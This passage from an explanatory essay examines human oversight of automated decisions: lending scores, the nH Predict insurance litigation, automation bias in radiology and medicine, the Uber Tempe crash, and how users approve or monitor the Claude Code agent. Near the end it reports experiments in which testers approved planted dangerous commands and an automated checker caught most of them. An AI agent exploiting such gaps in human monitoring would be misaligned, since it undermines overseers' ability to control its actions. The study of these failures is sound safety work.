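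Britain inherited Article 22 and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rule, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The act also relaxes the prohibition, so companies no longer need to fit one of the old exceptions unless they use sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. For an ordinary loan, whether advice has become the decision therefore mostly determines which safeguards a British lender owes, whereas under the EU rule it can determine whether the lender may use the system at all. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU rule too, by allowing solely automated decisions for a contract even where a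 person could have made them.

### An estimate with a target attached

The parties to the dispute over nursing-home care in the United States disagree about what the software does. Many older and disabled Americans receive Medicare, their public health insurance, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. Some of these plans hire naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, to manage care after a hospital stay. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how long she will need to stay in a nursing home.

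Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated the tool in a series reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They described Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The tool estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, and her insurer, which was not UnitedHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, she couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. Two days before the refusal, a naviHealth doctor had cited the estimate to argue that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed payment for more than three weeks of treatment. The ruling doesn't establish that the estimate caused the refusal, though the doctor evidently treated the estimate as a reason.

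The reporters' most serious allegation is that naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the days the tool projected, and later within 1 per cent (Association of Health Care Journalists, *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism*, 2024). On a stay of 16.6 days, 3 per cent is about twelve hours and 1 per cent is about four. If managers had to meet the target only on average, they could let one patient stay longer but would have to shorten other patients' stays. The reporters also found that when employees argued for more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* summarises STAT's further finding that the insurer pressed medical staff to cut off payments in line with the algorithm's calculations.

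UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a division of labour between about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 physicians. A coordinator, often a nurse or physical therapist, may approve further care but may not refuse it. If she can't establish that the care is necessary, she refers the case to a physician, who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. According to the memorandum, the tool helps families plan for the patient's return home and helps coordinators choose when to review whether the patient still needs to stay.

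Even on this account, the estimate influences when a patient has to show again that she needs care. That influence is modest if the reviewer is free to assess her and extend the stay. It is much stronger if the reported targets existed, because every extension would then count against the coordinator who granted it. The rule that coordinators can only approve protects patients as long as coordinators are not penalized for approving.

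No court has settled which account is true. Patients and their families sued in Minnesota, and in February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let the contract claims continue. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), a March order about evidence, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota expressly left open whether nH Predict was used to decide coverage. The order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusals of care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using the contractor and the tool together, the increase can't show which of them was responsible.

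The court ordered the company to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about this care. It did not require the tool's source code or data. That is reasonable for establishing who decided, because the code would show how nH Predict arrives at 16.6 days but not what happened to a coordinator who allowed 25. UnitedHealth had until 30 March to hand over the documents, according to STAT (2026). In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for the motion to let the case proceed on behalf of a class of patients.

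### Signs that advice has become the decision

The obvious measure is how often people depart from the machine's output. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances the tools don't account for. The German lenders apparently almost never departed from a low SCHUFA score.

However, an overall rate can suggest that officers judge independently even when they almost always follow the score for some applicants. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications, of which 700 score below 15 per cent and 300 above. The officers refuse 100 of the 700 despite their good scores and approve 3 of the 300 despite their bad ones. They depart from the score in about 10 per cent of all cases, but in only 1 per cent of those above 15 per cent. For these applicants the score is practically the decision, while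 for applicants below the line it is one consideration among several. The bank should therefore count departures separately for each kind of output, above all for the one that harms people.

The consequences for staff who depart from the machine's advice are at least as revealing, and an inspector can often find them in the organisation's own paperwork. An officer may have to write half a page to approve a loan against the score but only press a key to refuse it. She may lose a bonus if an approved loan goes bad, while nobody finds out about the good borrowers she turned away. Such rules discourage her from using her judgement without forbidding it. This is why the evaluation and disciplinary records matter so much in the nH Predict case.

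People also need information that the machine didn't use. Besides the criminal history, which the score largely reflected, the Loomis judge had the facts of the offence and both sides' arguments, which it didn't reflect. The loan officer's phone call gives her this kind of information, and without it she would have little basis for departing from the score.

An officer with 30 seconds per file doesn't have time to make the decision. People also have some tendency to follow a machine even when they have evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias, so even officers with enough time and information may not use them.

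### When following the score is good judgement

People may rarely depart from a score simply because it is good. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made part of this argument when it observed that judges and corrections officers had often settled questions such as the length of supervision by intuition or standard practice, and warned against conclusions about human nature that merely seem right at the moment. A judge who overrules an accurate tool on a hunch protects nobody. If the bank's officers are worse than the software at predicting who will repay, more overrides will mean more bad loans and probably more good applicants refused.

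This objection is right about departure rates, so nobody should set a quota for overrides. Its force in a particular case depends on how good the score is. The evidence on COMPAS in 2016 was mixed. Justice Abrahamson cited a New York study that put its accuracy at 71 per cent, and another in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed just as well. Wisconsin had not yet tested the tool on its own offenders, so a judge there had limited grounds for relying on it heavily, even if he doubted his own intuition.

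The bank can test its officers as well as its score. Suppose they overrule the software to approve 100 applicants, each given a 22 per cent chance of default. If the score is accurate and the officers have no insight beyond it, about 22 of those borrowers will default. If only 10 do, the officers are noticing something the score misses, and the bank should make it easier for them to act on it. If 25 do, the officers would do better to overrule the score less often. An officer who learns that her overrides turn out worse than the score predicts, and then follows it almost every time, is exercising good judgement. But the test requires overrides, and at three a month the bank would wait almost three years for 100 loans. If the officers never overrule the score, the bank will learn nothing about their judgement.

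Sound reliance differs from surrender in how the officer responds when she learns something that the score left out. If she trusts the software because of its record, she will still see that the score couldn't have reflected the operation, and she can approve the loan. If she follows it because of a rule, a target or a shortage of time, the news won't change her decision. An organisation can look for this difference by checking the files where such information turned up, to see whether the decision changed and what happened to the person who changed it.

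Under the SCHUFA ruling, a lender would not be exempt merely because it had good reason to rely on a credit score. The CJEU asked how strongly lenders relied on the score, not whether that reliance was justified. This is defensible because Article 22 protects the applicant, who faces the same difficulty either way. Even if the scoring is highly reliable, when a poor score almost always leads to refusal, a loan officer who rightly trusts it still can't tell the applicant how her score was calculated or correct a mistake in the data behind it.

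## How well do people correct a machine's recommendations?

When an AI advises a loan officer, or proposes a decision for her to approve, the bank usually wants her to catch the AI's mistakes. But she may also introduce new ones by overturning correct recommendations.

### The arithmetic of review

Take a decision with only two possible answers, such as approving or refusing a loan. Let e be the share of the machine's answers that are wrong, c the share of those wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right answers that she wrongly overturns. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is

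e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the machine's errors that she missed, and the second is the errors she introduced.

Suppose the software is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the officer corrects 40 per cent of its errors, and she wrongly overturns 5 per cent of its right answers. Out of 1,000 applications, the software gets 100 wrong. She corrects 40 and misses 60. She also overturns 45 of the 900 right answers, so the bank ends up with 105 wrong decisions. Her review has raised the error rate from 10 per cent to 10.5 per cent.

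The officer's review reduces errors only if she corrects more than she introduces, which means that ec must be greater than (1 − e)f. Equivalently, c/f must exceed (1 − e)/e, the odds that the machine is right. Here those odds are nine to one and her c/f is only eight to one, so her review increases errors.

In lending, an answer is wrong, for this purpose, if an officer who knew everything she could reasonably find out would have decided differently. Refusing the woman with the van is wrong because a phone call would have explained the gap in her income. Refusing an applicant with a 22 per cent chance of default isn't a mistake just because she would have repaid, since most applicants with that risk would.

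The formula also gives every mistake equal weight, though a bank may consider some worse than others. If the 40 corrections saved sound borrowers from rejection and the 45 new mistakes were small loans that went bad, the bank might well think the review worthwhile. It would then have to multiply each side of the condition by the harm done by one mistake of the kind counted on that side.

### Early experiments with risk scores

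In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested whether ordinary people can tell when to trust software's predictions. They asked people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to predict the risk posed by criminal defendants awaiting trial and by loan applicants. Almost every way of presenting the software's prediction made participants more accurate. However, they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the software's, and they didn't adjust how much they relied on it to match its performance. They also showed racial bias in how they responded to its predictions.

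In a second experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 lay participants make simulated decisions about pretrial detention and government home-improvement loans. They separated each participant's estimate of the risk from the decision that followed. In the loan setting, seeing the software's assessment made people less willing to lend at every level of perceived risk, which cut the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. In the pretrial setting, it made them more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent.

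The review formula would not capture this effect. An officer might estimate an applicant's risk of default at 12 per cent with or without the score, yet refuse him only when she sees the score, because it draws her attention to default. The bank would then lend less without anyone there having decided that it should. The participants weren't loan officers, but Green and Chen cite research in which judges and financial professionals showed many of the same biases as lay people.

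### When radiologists see a wrong suggestion

The figures in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) fit the formula almost exactly. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which built up trust, and then wrong for 12 of the next 40, so e is 30 per cent. The last column of the table applies the formula to the study's results.

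| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Only the very experienced radiologists improved on the suggestions, by about one percentage point. The others would have made fewer errors by accepting every suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against generalising these figures to practice because the system was simulated. The experimenters also set its error rate, and hospitals would be unlikely to buy a tool that misrated three mammograms in ten.

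The table doesn't show how many of the failures were due to the suggestions, because some of the images may have been hard. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, addressed this by having ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme examine the same 60 mammograms twice, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the median reader's detection rate was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the tool.

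So c depends on more than the reviewer. A bank that tested how often its officers found the right answer on files without scores could badly overestimate how many of the software's errors they would catch when they could see the score.

False alarms had the opposite effect. When the AI marked something suspicious on a mammogram without cancer, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the cases, compared with 21 per cent unaided. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise manufacturers to concentrate on avoiding misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms. Eye-tracking showed that readers fixated slightly less often on the cancers the AI had missed, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, but such a small change doesn't obviously explain a 32-point fall in detection. The study was a pilot in which everyone read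 unaided first, and the researchers had deliberately filled the set with the AI's mistakes.

Whether people correct an AI also depends on how much work it takes to disagree, particularly when the AI proposes and a person approves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A loan officer who has to justify every override in writing faces a similar extra effort.

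In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from West Point, the US military academy, had about 60 per cent lower odds than the general public of following a wrong AI recommendation on an easy identification task. The academy's training or its selection of applicants may explain the difference.

### Doctors and language models

A chatbot can explain its advice in fluent prose, which might make errors easier to spot or easier to believe. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.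 These doctors averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who got the unaltered recommendations.

The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse results than good advice, even among doctors who have learned to be wary of it. The trial is weaker evidence that the bad advice misled them, because it had no group without AI. Doctors who were shown the planted errors also went without good advice on those three cases, and they might have scored about the same on them unaided.

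Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores for the 50 participants of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors with the model could in principle have gained most of those 16 points by copying its answers, so they must have ignored or overruled much correct advice, which means that their f in the formula was too high.

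Both trials used written cases, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't simply copy the chatbot's assessments, but the notes would also have been hard to distinguish if the doctors had ignored those assessments.

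### Better than whom?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) shows how typical these findings are. It combines 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The analysis expresses differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

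People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.19). This last estimate rests on only 34 effects and is compatible with no gain, though the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

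When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study that used the same interface and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate at both. People were 81 per cent accurate at classifying birds and reached 90 per cent with the AI's help. They were only 55 per cent accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, and with the AI they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine.

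Those experiments mostly predate chatbots, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second gap shrinks to −0.20 without outlying experiments.

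The agents may have made mistakes that went unnoticed, because the researchers checked only small samples of their work. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone. Choosing the better performer after seeing the results also biases the comparison slightly against the combination when the two are close. But almost none of the studies overlap with those in the earlier analysis, so finding the same pattern twice is fairly strong evidence that it is real. The result is an average over very different tasks, so it can't predict what would happen at a particular bank.

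The relevant comparison depends on the bank's alternatives. If an officer has to decide every loan anyway, it matters that people usually do better with AI than without it. If the bank is considering adding an officer to software that already outperforms her, the experiments suggest that she will probably make the decisions less accurate. The bank might have moral reasons for wanting a human to make the final decision, but those reasons don't show that she will catch the software's errors.

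### Attempts to improve review

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but their record is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 one, studies with explanations showed larger gains over people alone, but those studies may have differed in other ways. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task unaided. By that standard, "no income from March to June" is a more useful explanation for a loan officer than a list of statistical weights, because she can check it against the bank statements in seconds but has no way to check the weights.

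The form of an explanation can matter a good deal. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked unaided, and the others received GPT-4's output as a bare diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses, or as step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI and by 7.2 points compared with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion between 63 and 80 per cent of the time when given the list, but only 30 per cent of the time when given the reasoning.

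Even so, GPT-4 alone beat every group. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected about 70 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, but there were more than two possible diagnoses in each case, so they may have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of these cases, and the radiologists overruled at most 9 per cent of its right answers. Since they still ended up less accurate than the model, they can have corrected no more than about 37 per cent of its wrong diagnoses. Counting every rejection as a correction would therefore make their success rate look almost twice as high as it was.

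Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane calls it the cheapest protection available. People who commit first can still be misled, however. Participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* interpreted X-rays before seeing the AI's feedback and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students.

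The remedy may also have a drawback. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who hadn't yet formed a hypothesis, but were of little benefit to those who had. A loan officer who has already made up her mind may be readier to reject both the software's errors and its correct answers, which would raise both c and f. The remedy also suits advice better than approval, because if the software has already drafted the refusal, the bank would have to hide the draft until she had recorded her own view.

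Showing how confident the AI is made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis either. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more elaborate version in a trial where 72 doctors used ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But the traffic light was based on ratings by three other language models, so it gave the doctors a second opinion, which may have helped them more than any change in their attitude to ChatGPT.

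A bank could also plant errors to keep its officers alert, much as airport security systems insert images of imaginary weapons into scans of real bags. Research on visual search supports the idea. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. Suppose the software gets 4 of the day's 400 applications wrong. If the bank added 20 files with deliberately wrong recommendations, the share of files with errors would rise from 1 per cent to almost 6 per cent. The bank would also learn something about c, since it would know the right answers to the planted files. But checking those files at ten minutes each would take more than three hours. The medical trials planted errors to measure how doctors react, so they can't show whether planting makes reviewers more careful.

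Reviewers might also improve if they learned how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most had overlooked ways of helping participants learn. Studies that gave feedback on outcomes had somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative. Loan officers, however, can get such feedback only for the applicants they approve.

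The 2026 analysis suggests dividing the work instead. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't establish that the division caused the improvement. At the bank, the officer might leave the calculation of default risk to the software and make phone calls to find out why a file looks odd, which the software can't do.

### What happens as the machine improves

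As e falls, there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers that could be wrongly changed. The table shows the effect on the officer who corrects 40 per cent of errors.

| Machine's error rate (e) | How many times larger than f must c be? | Highest f at which her review still helps | Error rate after review if f stays at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 17% | 21.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% | 10.5% |
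| 2% | 49 | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| 0.5% | 199 | 0.2% | 5.3% |

If the software is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the same officer triples the error rate. To lower it, she would have to overturn fewer than one in 120 of the software's correct answers.

f would probably fall below 5 per cent, because people tend to interfere less when they see that a machine is usually right. But c may fall too. If the software's errors are like the rare targets in Wolfe's research, officers will miss a larger share of them as they become scarcer. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports experiments in which systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and then to overlook even obvious errors. If an officer ends up accepting every recommendation, c and f are both zero, and the bank is paying for a review that doesn't change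 the error rate.

A very accurate machine can still be wrong fairly often about some kinds of case. Suppose software with a 2 per cent error rate overall is wrong about 30 per cent of applicants with an unexplained gap in their income. The officer who would triple the overall error rate by reviewing every file would, by reviewing only these applicants' files, reduce the error rate among them from 30 to 21.5 per cent. She might reduce it further, because with fewer files to read she would have time to ring the applicants.

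## What can a supervisor do when the machine acts by itself?

If the bank's software sends its refusals at five o'clock unless the loan officer stops them, the letters will go out even if she does nothing. Her veto protects an applicant only if she notices that a refusal is wrong and acts before five. If the software refuses people immediately, within limits that the risk director has set, she can't stop a refusal before it goes out. Either way, her job changes from deciding loans to monitoring the software's decisions, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

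### The ironies of automation

Engineers often automate a process because they regard its human operator as inefficient and unreliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that they then leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. In the industrial plants she mainly had in mind, those tasks were watching the automatic controls and taking over when they failed.

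An operator who seldom controls the plant gets worse at it. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may have become a beginner again. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong and they need unusual skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. A bank would have the same problem if none of its officers had ever judged a loan without software.

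A supervisor also loses track of what is going on. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for that. Researchers call this loss of practice and awareness the out-of-the-loop problem, although a supervisor with a veto is still on the loop. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which 30 people ran a simulated control task with various levels of automation. Under normal conditions, they benefited most when the machine carried out the actions. But when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves found it harder to recover.

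Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls may also compensate for a developing fault so well that nobody sees it until it is beyond control.

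Bainbridge also doubted that a person can check a computer that makes better decisions than they do, and called it an impossible task. The computer works faster and weighs more factors, so the person can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The loan officer has a better chance because her phone calls give her information that the software lacks, but she can't call everyone before five o'clock.

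Bainbridge considered remedies such as letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift and having them practise on a simulator. She thought it a mistake to make the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. A bank that plants errors should therefore at least tell its officers that it does so. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. She argued that the response has to be automatic when a failure unfolds within a few seconds. If engineers couldn't make that response reliable, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

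### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over if the software failed. The table follows the account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash.

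| Time before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Reclassified her several times, as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Calculated that a collision was imminent and suppressed braking for one second, without an alert | Looked up about one second before impact |
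| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Disengaged when she took the wheel | Began to steer left |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, and it hit her at 39 mph. In the nearly six seconds between detection and impact, the software never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements and usually treated her as stationary. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

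Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but she got no warning that she needed to. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. If a crash had become unavoidable, it sounded the alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact, so the design left the worst emergencies to the operator.

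The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency brakes, but Uber's setup disabled them whenever its software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency brakes avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the brakes would have worked. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on the brake commands, and both systems could then run together.

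Vasquez looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. According to the NTSB, her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. An operator who waited for the software's alert would have had a fifth of a second. So Vasquez had the authority to prevent the crash, and would have been able to if she had watched the road.

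The investigators found that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software driving. Until autumn 2017, each car had carried a second employee, who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, partly to put more cars on the road. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. In less than a year before the crash, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, dismissing nine and retraining the others, so it had good reason to know that operators sometimes stopped watching.

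The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These findings explain the accident but do not determine legal liability.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that, without a second employee in the car,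 a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

Both arguments have some force. The crash happened about 39 minutes after the car entered public roads, but Vasquez looked away for the longest stretch in the first 20 minutes, so the half-hour limit on attention doesn't excuse her. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it. Vasquez is an imperfect example because she could have prevented the death by looking up a few seconds earlier. Yet Uber had removed the other protections and relied on one employee's attention, which it hardly ever checked. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's gaze in real time and removed the one-second delay.

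### Do experienced users supervise AI agents better?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's products, including Claude Code, an agent that edits programs and runs commands on a user's computer. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. They could instead let it act without asking and interrupt if they disliked what it was doing, which changed their role from a gate to a switch in Baum and Laux's terms.

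Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions chose it in over 40 per cent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to watching for trouble.

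That is plausible, but the figures don't show that the new strategy catches more mistakes. Suppose a beginner must approve each action and interrupts five times in 100 turns of ten actions each, which gives her 1,000 chances to refuse an action. An experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts nine times makes four more interruptions but gives up all 1,000 chances to refuse. She may also interrupt more because she is no longer prompted to approve or refuse each action, or because she gives the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Not all interruptions are corrections. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32 per cent of them, but in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had enough help to carry on alone.

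The experienced user may not have lost much, because later data suggest she would not have used those 1,000 chances very carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

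An automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Human reviewers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the checker alone. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage than real users would. Anthropic was also arguing for making the checker the default for many customers, a change it made in August 2026. Still, the gap between the reviewers and the checker is so large that more careful users would probably not close it.

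The experiment doesn't settle whether experienced users supervise well, because it compared an automated checker with people who approve commands, and none of them were watching an agent that ran without asking. A quarter of Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks switched off, and the company didn't report how many dangerous commands those users caught by interrupting. To find out, researchers would have to plant such commands in runs where the agent doesn't ask for approval, in a setting where the commands could do no harm, and count how many people stopped them in time.

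People seem to pay more attention to what an agent is trying to do than to how it does it. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented for approval. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, estimates that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The bank's risk director likewise spends a week arguing about the 15 per cent threshold but never opens a file.

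This division of labour is risky because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code that the user later reviews. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the finding at least suggests that warnings aren't enough.

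One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Another said that following the agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

### When there is too much to watch

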